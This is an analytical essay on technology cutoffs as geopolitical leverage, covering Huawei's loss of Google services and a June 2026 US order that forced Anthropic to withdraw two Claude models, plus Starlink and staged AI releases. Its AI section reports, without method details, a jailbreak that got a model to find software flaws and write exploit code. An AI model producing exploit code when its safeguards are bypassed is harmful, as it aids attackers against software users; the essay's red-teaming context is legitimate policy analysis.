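Google publishes the core of Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones, as open-source code that any manufacturer may install and change without permission. Manufacturers need a license to include Google apps such as Gmail, Maps and YouTube, or the Play Store, from which most users outside China get their other apps. Google allows these only on models that have passed its security and compatibility tests.

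The licence also covers background services that other companies' apps rely on, so a manufacturer that loses it loses much more than Google's own apps. The developer of a taxi app, for example, has probably not built its own maps or alert system, so the app uses Google's services to show the map, to tell the passenger that the car has arrived and perhaps to take payment. On a phone with only the open core, the app may install but show a blank map, or it may not start at all.

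### What the 2019 listing took away

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names organisations that companies may not supply with American technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) required a licence for everything subject to American export rules, and officials were to presume that they would refuse one. The stated grounds included an indictment accusing Huawei of breaking American sanctions on Iran. The department also listed 68 Huawei affiliates outside the United States, because the government expected Huawei to use them to get round the restrictions.

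The department softened the order within days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) let companies keep supporting existing Huawei phones for 90 days if the model was publicly available by 16 May. Further temporary licences followed, and Gizmodo (2020) reported that Google was still updating the older models in February 2020. Whether a phone had Google's support therefore depended on when the model came out. Android Central's *From the Editor's Desk* (2020) compares two expensive Huawei phones released a few months apart. The P30 Pro kept Google's services and security updates, but the Mate 30 Pro never had them.

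Huawei could still put Android's open-source code on new phones, since anyone may use it. But owners could not reliably add Google's apps themselves. Google said in a statement, reprinted in CnTechPost's *Google warns users of risks of sideloading its apps on Huawei devices* (2020), that it does not let its services run on uncertified models. American law now prevented it from working with Huawei to certify new ones.

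### Sales inside and outside China

China already blocked Google's services, so phone users there had long relied on local apps and stores. Fortune (2019) predicted that the order would matter little in China and be "a complete disaster" elsewhere. Huawei's revenue, in billions of yuan, developed as follows:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer devices, worldwide | 348.9 | 467.3 | 482.9 | 243.4 |
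| China, all businesses | 372.2 | 506.7 | 584.9 | 413.3 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa, all businesses | 204.5 | 206.0 | 180.8 | 131.5 |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific, all businesses | 81.9 | 70.5 | 64.5 | 53.7 |

The figures come from Huawei's *Annual Report 2019* and *2021 Annual Report* and, for most of 2020, Global Times. The regional rows include network equipment, so they understate how much phone sales changed.

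Huawei's revenue in China grew by 36 per cent in 2019. NDTV attributes some of its phone sales there to patriotic buying, and if that is right, the sanctions helped those sales. Revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa hardly grew, and in the rest of Asia-Pacific it fell by 14 per cent, which Huawei blamed partly on the loss of Google. Counterpoint Research (2020) estimates that China's share of Huawei's phone shipments rose from about half in 2018 to more than 70 per cent in 2019. Huawei estimated that the damage to its consumer business that year was $10 billion or more, about 15 per cent of what the business earned. That estimate depends on how fast Huawei thinks it would otherwise have grown.

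European buyers reacted before any Huawei phone had lost Google services. Less than three weeks after the listing, an analyst told Bloomberg that demand had "dropped off a cliff" because people feared that Huawei phones would soon be out of date, according to the South China Morning Post's *Wary European smartphone buyers are helping Trump* (2019). The drop may not have lasted. *Threats, Bans, and Competition* (Elsas-Nicolle, 2025) found that Huawei kept its European market share in the short term while its prices fell by an average of 4.2 per cent. Prices did not fall for Honor, which was Huawei's cheaper brand. Elsas-Nicolle infers that press coverage, mostly about Huawei by name, was one of the main causes.

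### Google or chips?

Huawei's phone shipments fell by 82 per cent in 2021, from 189.7 million to 35.0 million. Two other events in 2020 make it hard to attribute this fall to a delayed effect of losing Google.

One was a May 2020 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) that extended American controls to certain foreign-made products destined for Huawei. Huawei designed its own phone processors but relied on factories abroad to make the advanced ones, and those factories used American technology. The other was the sale of Honor that November, which TechCentral describes as a way to keep the brand alive. In Gizchina's *Global smartphone market ends 2021 with a 3.4% YoY growth*, the 2020 figure for Huawei still includes Honor, while the 2021 figure does not. Adding Honor's 39.8 million phones back to the 2021 figure makes the fall about 61 per cent.

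Sales in China help to separate the effect of losing Google's services from other causes, because they did not depend on those services. Huawei's revenue in China rose for two years after the listing, then fell by about 30 per cent in 2021, compared with 27 per cent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. If the loss of Google's services had been the main cause that year, revenue should have fallen much less in China. Ken Hu, one of Huawei's chairmen, had already blamed a chip shortage for the phone business's weakness in 2020, according to Fortune (2021). The comparison is rough, since the sale of Honor also reduced revenue and many European buyers had presumably left before 2021.

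The months before the chip rule took full effect are also hard to interpret. According to Canalys, a market research firm, Huawei's shipments outside mainland China fell by 27 per cent in the second quarter of 2020. But this was early in the pandemic, and Samsung, which still had Google's services, shipped 30 per cent fewer phones worldwide. The evidence from 2019 is better, and it suggests that losing Google's services hurt Huawei abroad but did not come close to destroying its phone business, which the loss of chips damaged far more.

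*Who Bears the Costs of Technology Sanctions* treats Google's services and 5G chips as two separate features of a phone and models how European and American buyers respond when Huawei loses them. The paper finds that the sanctions cut Huawei's profits and caused considerable losses to European consumers but left American consumers largely unaffected. A threat of such sanctions is easier to believe because they do so little harm to American consumers.

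### Seven years of rebuilding

Huawei first had to replace Google's services while keeping Android's open core. It expanded its app store, AppGallery, and a set of programming services for maps, accounts, alerts and payments, and raised its fund for outside developers to $1 billion. The size of the programming services gives some idea of how much a phone platform contains besides the open core. By 2021 they had grown to 69 toolkits with 21,738 programming interfaces, the individual commands through which an app can use a service.

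Besides engineering a replacement for Android, Huawei had to attract developers, who don't want to write apps for a system with few users, and users, who don't want a phone with few apps. When Huawei lost its Android licence, Fortune (2019) reported that even Microsoft had failed to establish a rival system.

Huawei began developing its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in 2015, four years before the listing, with industrial machines and self-driving vehicles in mind, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's HarmonyOS hits 8 million developers as it seeks ecosystem independence* (2025). The early versions were based on Android (Fortune, 2024), so Huawei could build a large user base before asking developers to rewrite their apps. In early 2024 HarmonyOS had 17 per cent of the Chinese smartphone market, slightly more than Apple's system.

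Then Huawei dropped Android altogether. HarmonyOS 5, which it launched in October 2024, contains no Android code and does not run Android apps directly. Yicai Global's *Devices Running on Huawei's HarmonyOS 5 Top 20 Million* reports that the new system took ten months to reach its first 10 million devices and only two more to reach 20 million. In November 2026 Huawei announced that versions 5 to 7 were running on more than 100 million phones, tablets and computers and offered over 460,000 apps and services, according to Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026). (An older figure of 900 million devices, from 2024, refers to the earlier system.)

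It is harder to tell how complete the app selection is. In June 2026 Shenzhen Government Online reported that 23,000 apps and services had been fully adapted to the new system, but in August Huawei counted more than 100,000 "native" apps. The two figures are presumably based on different definitions.

Eric Xu, another Huawei chairman, compared the change that August to replacing an engine in flight. Ye (2026), in *华为徐直军：鸿蒙终端设备将突破1亿*, reports Xu's claim that users were happier with the most popular apps than before HarmonyOS 5. Xu also acknowledged a year of fixes in response to complaints, so early users evidently had worse apps for a while. He said Huawei had regained first place in Chinese phone shipments and that its new products used Chinese-made chips.

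Most of this recovery took place in China, the one large market where Huawei had never needed Google. DIGITIMES's *Huawei targets 100 million HarmonyOS 6 devices* (2026) describes expansion abroad as the next step. Seven years after the listing, Huawei has therefore shown that it can replace Android at home, but it has not yet shown that it can win back European buyers without Google.

### Why the open core was not enough, and why the engineers mattered

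Android's open-source code was adequate for Huawei's new phones in China, where companies had already built app stores, maps and payment systems that did not depend on Google. It was nearly useless in Europe, where most apps relied on Google's services. Open code is a good fallback only where someone has built the services around it, and the same may prove true of open-weight AI models.

Huawei could build the rest because the United States had left its workforce intact when it cut off its supplies. The company had more than 194,000 employees when it published its 2019 report, including people who had been working on an operating system for years. It could also afford to keep them. In 2021, when revenue fell by 29 per cent, Huawei still spent 142.7 billion yuan, or 22.4 per cent of revenue, on research and development. That sum included work on chips and networks, and the share spent on HarmonyOS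 is unknown.

A skilled workforce was probably necessary for Huawei's recovery but clearly not sufficient. Microsoft also had skilled engineers and plenty of money, and its phone platform failed. Huawei had a huge home market where Google did not compete, and some customers bought its phones because of the sanctions. Few companies or countries would have all these advantages, and recovery would be even harder if the lost service had been doing the engineers' work.

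### The four questions for phone platforms

Google's services were deeply built into the phones of most people outside China, and other companies' apps depended on them. People in China hardly used Google's services. The cutoff also disrupted very little at first, because phones people already owned kept working.

European users could switch by choosing another brand when they next needed a phone. Switching was far harder for Huawei, which took more than five years to launch a system without Android code, and outside developers had to rewrite their apps for it.

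European users had an excellent fallback, since Samsung, Apple and Xiaomi sold phones with full app stores. *Quantifying Supply Chain Risk with Sales Data in the Smartphone Industry*, an earlier version of the work on who bore the costs, finds that these three companies took most of the market share Huawei lost. It also finds that European buyers valued Google's services highly, which helps explain why the open core was a poor fallback for Huawei.

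The cutoff was public and partial, and whether a phone kept Google services depended on when its model was released. Huawei had little reason to expect that compliance would bring Google back. Its Entity List listing named no conditions for removal, and the committee that runs the list can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Huawei spent the following years making itself independent of Google, so an American offer to restore the services would now be worth much less to it than in 2019.

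## An AI cutoff in practice: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Phones that people already owned kept working after the United States cut Huawei off from Google, but people who lose access to an AI model that runs only in data centres can't keep using it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to deny every foreign national access to its two most capable models. Within hours Anthropic had disabled both for everyone, including Americans, and the public one did not return until 1 July. This is the clearest case so far of a state cutting other countries off from frontier models, although the US government may not have intended to do so.

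### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Fable was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked dangerous. Mythos had fewer safeguards and could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

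The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, while its other models remained available.

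The British government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. By Monday the company's technical staff were negotiating at the Commerce Department, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

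On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a second letter. It allowed named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 companies and institutions were to regain access, according to Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

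Fable stayed off for a few more days. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on access for Mythos's foreign partners, even though the law no longer required a licence.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's answer

The alarm began after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In his first letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick attributed the order to fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

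David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly defended the order. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic had refused. According to Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks said the jailbreak gave access to a working cyber weapon.

Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and the flaws it exposed were minor. It later tested other models on the same material, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If those tests are right, the order took away only what an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites a *New York Times* report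 that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the capabilities it described.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. The order may have been punitive, but the government also persuaded OpenAI, with which it had no such dispute, to limit its next model to vetted partners at first.

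Anthropic ended the dispute by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the Fable that users got back was slightly worse than before.

### When using a model counts as an export

Export controls traditionally apply to something that crosses a border, such as a chip or a file of source code. They also cover "deemed exports", in which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. That is why the order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff. A Fable user in Paris received only answers, but the Commerce Department treated that access as an export.

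Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The second allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

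The department had previously taken the opposite view of remote access. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, it held that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

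Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things the department might have meant to control. The model's parameters fit the law best, but controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the problem. Dangerous answers, such as working attack code, arguably count as controlled technology too. A control on any use of the model would be the broadest reading and the hardest to defend, because the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

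Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The government withdrew the controls a week later, probably before a court had considered the case.

The uncertainty may matter less for leverage than it seems, because a provider with much to lose will usually obey an order before disputing it. When Farrell and Newman wrote in 2019, the United States lacked the institutions to shut other states out of internet communications. In June 2026 the Commerce Department shut other states out of two AI models by sending a letter to one company, without notice or public consultation. The department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and Anthropic complied the same evening while saying that it disagreed. SWIFT had likewise given in to Washington in 2018, although no American law clearly bound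 it.

### What users lost

The cutoff ended all access to two models, but Anthropic's customers could still use everything else the company offered. Fable had been public for three days, so hardly anyone can have built it deeply into their work. It was then unavailable for about six times that long.

An ordinary user could switch models with almost no trouble. When Fable disappeared from the menu, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel chose Anthropic's older Opus model and carried on, as he recounts in *The Anthropic Fable Farce*. With invented figures, if Fable was worth 100 a month to such a user and Opus 90, going without Fable for a little under three weeks would have lost the user about 6 in value, with nothing to add for the switch itself. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, the user would have had to move to another company or do without.

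Mythos was probably the more serious loss, although far fewer organisations had it. They used it to look for software flaws before attackers found them, and according to Anthropic no other model was as good at this. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access with no warning and no contractual remedy. A bank that loses such a tool for two weeks may suffer no harm, or it may miss a flaw that an attacker finds. Nobody has published a count of the flaws missed during the cutoff.

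Legion made the strongest claim of harm. In its complaint, it called the damage "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could never regain competitive ground lost during a suspension, according to Business Today (2026). Legion was a plaintiff seeking urgent relief, and its claim about competitive ground is hard to accept because its competitors lost the same two models on the same evening and had the same alternatives. Legion had also been in business before Fable existed.

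Usage data give only a rough idea of who moved to rivals. OpenRouter, which lets developers send requests to many companies' models, publishes data on its traffic. In June, total traffic grew, Anthropic's share fell, and the share of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose. But the shift to Chinese models had begun long before. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. Z.ai also released a new model, GLM-5.2, on 13 June, the day after the order, and a good new model would have gained users anyway. OpenRouter's customers are also unrepresentative, since they have chosen a service that makes changing models easy.

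Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release of GLM-5.2, and of an open model from Rio de Janeiro's city government a day later, as responses to the order. Neither developer could have built a model overnight, but they could quickly change their advertising. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a model that any company could download and run regardless of borders. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, similarly advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

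There is good evidence that rivals saw an opportunity, but little evidence that customers left because of the order. Beyond the traffic figures and Legion's complaint, almost nobody seems to have measured the effects, and there is no public estimate of how much any country lost.

### A kill switch for Europe?

Many European politicians took the order as proof that the United States could and would disconnect them. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called it a clear case of a "kill switch". Bruno Retailleau, on the French right, warned that a nation dependent on others for technology can be unplugged overnight, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of a digital colony. The British government was already using Claude in public services. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the world's most advanced AI had been "cut off for everyone in Britain", according to City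 AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

Americans lost access to the models as well. This is the main argument that Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, makes against the European reading. According to press reports that Christakis cites, the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, for all users. When it decided to force a withdrawal, it had no obvious law for taking a product away from Americans. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to stopping it, and no agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against an unsafe drug. Export control law was ready to use, and it applies to foreigners. On this view, the order was worded to fit the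 available law, so its wording is weak evidence of who the target was.

Christakis still criticizes that wording because it left an American criminal's access untouched while denying the models to a French or British security team protecting a hospital. The lack of hostile intent also does not make Europe less dependent, since one government was still able to withdraw a frontier capability from the whole world within hours, on evidence it did not publish.

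Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reached a similar conclusion. He argued that a ban on foreigners alone was so unworkable that it was implausible as the order's real purpose. The second letter partly undercuts this argument. In it, the Commerce Department listed approved organisations and exempted their foreign employees, so Anthropic only needed to know which organisation an account belonged to and did not have to check anyone's nationality. For four days, selected American organisations could use Mythos and, as far as the published accounts show, no foreign organisation could. Two weeks of negotiation had been enough to make a selective cutoff work, at least for a model with a short list of vetted customers.

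The letter doesn't prove that Washington had wanted this from the start. Every American organisation not on the list remained shut out, as did all of Fable's users. A government that reopened a risky model in stages might well begin with power grids and banks at home, where it knows the operators and can supervise them. Martin's point is therefore a fairly sound reading of the 12 June order, especially for Fable, but it gives other countries little assurance about future orders. A later order could name a country instead of a nationality. A provider can close accounts by billing address or block connections from a territory far more easily than it can find out whether a user in Chicago is Canadian. Some individuals would get round the block, but a ministry could hardly run its services through disguised accounts.

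Martin did not treat the episode as harmless either, and warned that the United States has leverage over the whole range of AI inputs, not only models.

### Pressure on a company, with no demand on a state

Coercion requires a demand as well as a loss. Neither the reports of Lutnick's two letters nor the analyses by Chavez and Christakis mention a demand on any foreign government. Britain asked for an exemption and was not asked for anything in return. Chavez describes the order as a general withdrawal from foreign markets more than a cutoff aimed at any particular country.

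The government's stated purpose explains the absence. If officials feared that Fable's safeguards were too weak, only Anthropic could fix the problem. A trade or defence concession from France or Britain would not have stopped a Russian intelligence officer from using the jailbreak. A foreign government would have faced the same chance of a cutoff whether or not it complied with American wishes, so *p* equalled *r* in the earlier formula and the cutoff could not extract concessions from it. For European governments, the cutoff was a side effect of a dispute between Washington and an American company.

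Anthropic's position was quite different, because its own actions could bring the models back. It trained the new classifier and promised the government expanded access to important new models and their safeguards before release. It also offered dedicated staff, significant computing power for government research, and its reports on misuse before publication. Lutnick's second letter mentioned these commitments alongside the company's "significant progress". This looks like leverage over a provider, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that risk measures may serve as political leverage over the industry. It is unclear how much Anthropic conceded because of the pressure, because it had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and days before the order its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power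 to block dangerous models.

Even without a demand, the episode probably changed how other governments would judge a future threat. They learned that the United States would act within hours and refuse an exemption to a close ally. They also saw it hurt American users and reverse course in less than three weeks. Rozenshtein had expected the government to want a quick settlement, since a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A threat to withdraw a model for a few weeks is therefore easier to believe than a threat to withdraw it for years, unless the provider can keep serving Americans in the meantime, for example through an arrangement like that of 26 June.

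It also showed how weak a promise of restoration can be. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Allied leaders reportedly responded at the G7 summit in June by discussing a channel through which trusted partners could regain access. Such a channel would have spared them much of the June cutoff, but it would also give Washington a list from which it could remove a single country, and it could attach demands to membership.

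## Partial cutoffs: Starlink, office software and staged AI releases

By late June 2026 the US government had begun deciding which organisations could use Mythos, as well as whether anyone could. A provider that runs a service from its own machines can usually cut off a single user, region or function. Companies had already done this during a war and in a court's email system.

### Starlink in Ukraine

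Starlink is the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Unlike a GPS receiver, a Starlink terminal transmits as well as receives, so SpaceX can locate each terminal and switch it off. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian soldiers used Starlink to communicate, fly drones and aim long-range artillery. According to Fortune (2023), they had no viable alternative.

In September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake territory in the south, Starlink failed along part of the front. Reuters reported almost three years later that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had ordered the outage. Three people familiar with the order said he told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, according to Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). RBC-Ukraine reports that staff deactivated at least a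 hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and Ukrainian troops failed to encircle a Russian position at Beryslav. SpaceX disputes the report, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*. Russian forces left the city of Kherson that November anyway, so the outage probably delayed the campaign more than it changed the result.

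In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, publicly said the company had also acted to restrict Ukraine's use of Starlink with drones, but declined to say how. Military communications were acceptable but offensive uses were not, according to Free Malaysia Today's *SpaceX curbed Ukraine’s use of Starlink internet for drones* (2023). Shotwell said the contract was meant for humanitarian purposes, such as internet access for hospitals and banks.

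SpaceX could directly stop the particular use it wanted to prevent, so it did not need to threaten Ukraine or win its agreement. Chavez points out that it did not need an order from the US government either, which was arming Ukraine at the time. A dependent state therefore has to worry about the decisions of both the provider and the provider state, and good relations with one do not guarantee good treatment by the other.

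### The prosecutor's email

American sanctions caused trouble over a single email account at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, that of its prosecutor, Karim Khan. The United States sanctioned him because of the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Such sanctions make it unlawful for American companies to do business with the person named, and Microsoft hosted the court's email.

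Khan reportedly lost access to his account. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him, but later corrected that testimony. According to Chavez, the correction followed reports that Microsoft had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

If that reporting is right, the threat of a total cutoff led to a partial one. Losing email for the whole staff would have been far worse for the court than closing one account, so it had a strong reason to comply. Dropping the arrest warrant would have been a much greater concession, and the court might have preferred to change email providers instead. The dispute over who disconnected Khan also illustrates how a provider can leave the last step to its customer, which makes it harder to establish who was responsible.

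### Ways to narrow access to an AI model

An AI provider can restrict access more selectively than in these cases, because every request reaches its servers from a known account. Most documented limits on AI models had safety or commercial reasons, and none came with a published demand on a foreign government. But a government making such a demand could use the same controls.

The simplest control is a list of approved customers. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, in April 2026, it gave access only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The foreign partners soon lost their access. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) points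 out that the June order came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced the expansion.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a shorter list of about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a milder arrangement, in which the company limited the release at the government's request and shared the partners' names with it. A White House official denied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI had needed approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and pointing to an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory licensing of AI models. But the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

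In July two people told CNBC that the Trump administration was now choosing which companies could use the newest AI models, a choice developers had previously made. CNBC's article, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, also reports that the White House denied that it approves releases. If the two people were right, foreign governments have no published order to challenge, because the administration is making informal requests.

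Providers also restrict access by country and ownership. Anthropic keeps a list of supported countries, which includes the United Arab Emirates. According to tbreak, customers there could use Fable 5.1 when it came out in September, while Mythos 5.1 went only to certain American organisations. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported countries such as China.

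Limits on capability affect some professions much more than others. When Fable 5 launched, its classifiers sent requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Most programmers would rarely have noticed, but biologists lost most of the new model's benefits. Anthropic can also lift each limit separately, and planned to let selected biology researchers use Fable without the biology safeguards while keeping the cyber ones. A provider that can adjust the limits for one laboratory could probably adjust them for one country, although nobody has reported a government ordering it to.

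Providers could also limit how much each customer uses a model, because computing power is scarce. They meter use in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Anthropic expected so much demand for Fable 5 that it planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge separately until it had more capacity. OpenAI limited an especially fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol to selected customers, also because capacity was short. Neither company rationed by country, but if one did, a ministry could keep its account and still be unable to do large jobs. An allowance that covers drafting letters may be too small for checking every tax return.

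A provider can also make some users wait. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, depends on getting them before the public does. American developers had voluntarily given it early access, and they benefited from its work. In a brief first test of Fable 5, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of request), while Anthropic's bug bounty had found none in over 1,000 hours.

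In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, although similar American bodies had. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Later that month, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official said this was to make sure that US systems were secure first, and also defended the policy "because they're American companies".

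A wait of a few weeks would inconvenience most customers, but it could prevent AISI from finding a flaw before the public gets the model. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes AISI's access as patronage that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspected, of the US government. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October *Telegraph* report that the administration had reversed its request. The reports mention no British concession in return.

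### Will access to the best models stay selective?

Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that limits of this kind will become normal. A model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous until defenders have fixed them, so the developer has reason to serve trusted defenders first. Intelligence agencies may also want a delay, since a new model could expose flaws that they are exploiting. Developers also want to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its model on a better model's answers. If rivals can catch up in six months this way, the developer has only six months to earn back its research costs. Leicht therefore expects stricter identity checks and more exclusions on geopolitical grounds.

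The argument from computing power is probably the more original. A software company can sell another licence at almost no cost, so it wants every customer it can get. A heavy user of a frontier model, however, takes up chips that could serve someone else. Leicht does not expect greater efficiency to solve this problem, because it makes last year's capabilities cheaper while businesses compete over this year's. American firms might even get the right to buy first.

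Leicht also expects that a government which controls access for security reasons will eventually use that control for other ends. He thinks the Trump administration habitually links unrelated issues, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade. All this would create a queue in which a new model went first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders and vetted firms. Everyone else would get unrestricted access only once the next model had entered the queue.

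Commercial pressure pushes companies toward wider release, and in 2026 it often outweighed the reasons for limiting access. OpenAI publicly objected to the limits on GPT-5.6 and released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public version of Mythos. Less than three months later it released one, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out. Prices also fell. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.2 costs a fifth less than Mythos 5, although a model that uses more tokens for a task may still cost more to run.

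James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, adds that the United States overestimates how far ahead its technology is. He thinks sudden controls mostly push customers towards Chinese open-weight models.

The quick reopenings are weaker evidence against Leicht than they look, because he also expects each model to reach nearly everyone eventually. Shorter waits from one model to the next would count against his view, but there is no clear trend so far. Glasswing had partners in more than fifteen countries by June, yet in September Mythos 5.1 started again with only American organisations. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, is available to vetted organisations that apply.

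Competition also protects foreign customers less than it seems to. In Anthropic's own comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 at business workflows, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes close to it on one of two programming tests. This competition gives each company a strong reason to sell widely, but the US government has legal power over all three. Only a good supplier outside the United States would limit that power, much as a bank outside the Western coalition does in finance. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect future access to depend on the speed of progress and the frontier gap. If progress is fast and the gap is large, they expect sharp restrictions on the best models and expect allies to lobby for a favoured tier.

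### Why a smaller threat may be easier to use

Threatening a partial cutoff can give more leverage than threatening a total one, because the target is more likely to believe it. A government may doubt that an ally would cut it off completely but readily believe that the ally would impose a three-month delay. Suppose the target would lose 720 over two years from a total cutoff, but puts the chance of one at only 0.15 if it refuses (*p*) and 0.05 if it complies (*r*). By the earlier formula, (*p* − *r*) × the loss, the threat is worth 72. If a partial cutoff would mean a loss of 6 a month, or 144 over the same period, and *p* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.1, that threat is worth about 101.

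The threat is credible partly because the provider keeps most of its revenue. If computing power is scarce, the provider may lose almost nothing, because it can sell the freed capacity to another customer. Cutting off a GPS user saves the United States nothing, since serving one more receiver costs nothing. The scarcity that Leicht describes would therefore make threats more credible as well as make access selective.

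A provider state can also tighten a partial cutoff in steps. It might first delay new models, then limit how much the target can use, and then block capabilities that matter to the target's banks or laboratories. At each step it can still threaten further restrictions or offer to lift existing ones. Chavez recommends lesser measures such as throttling before any full cutoff to protect allies, but the same sequence would also suit a government that wanted to pressure them.

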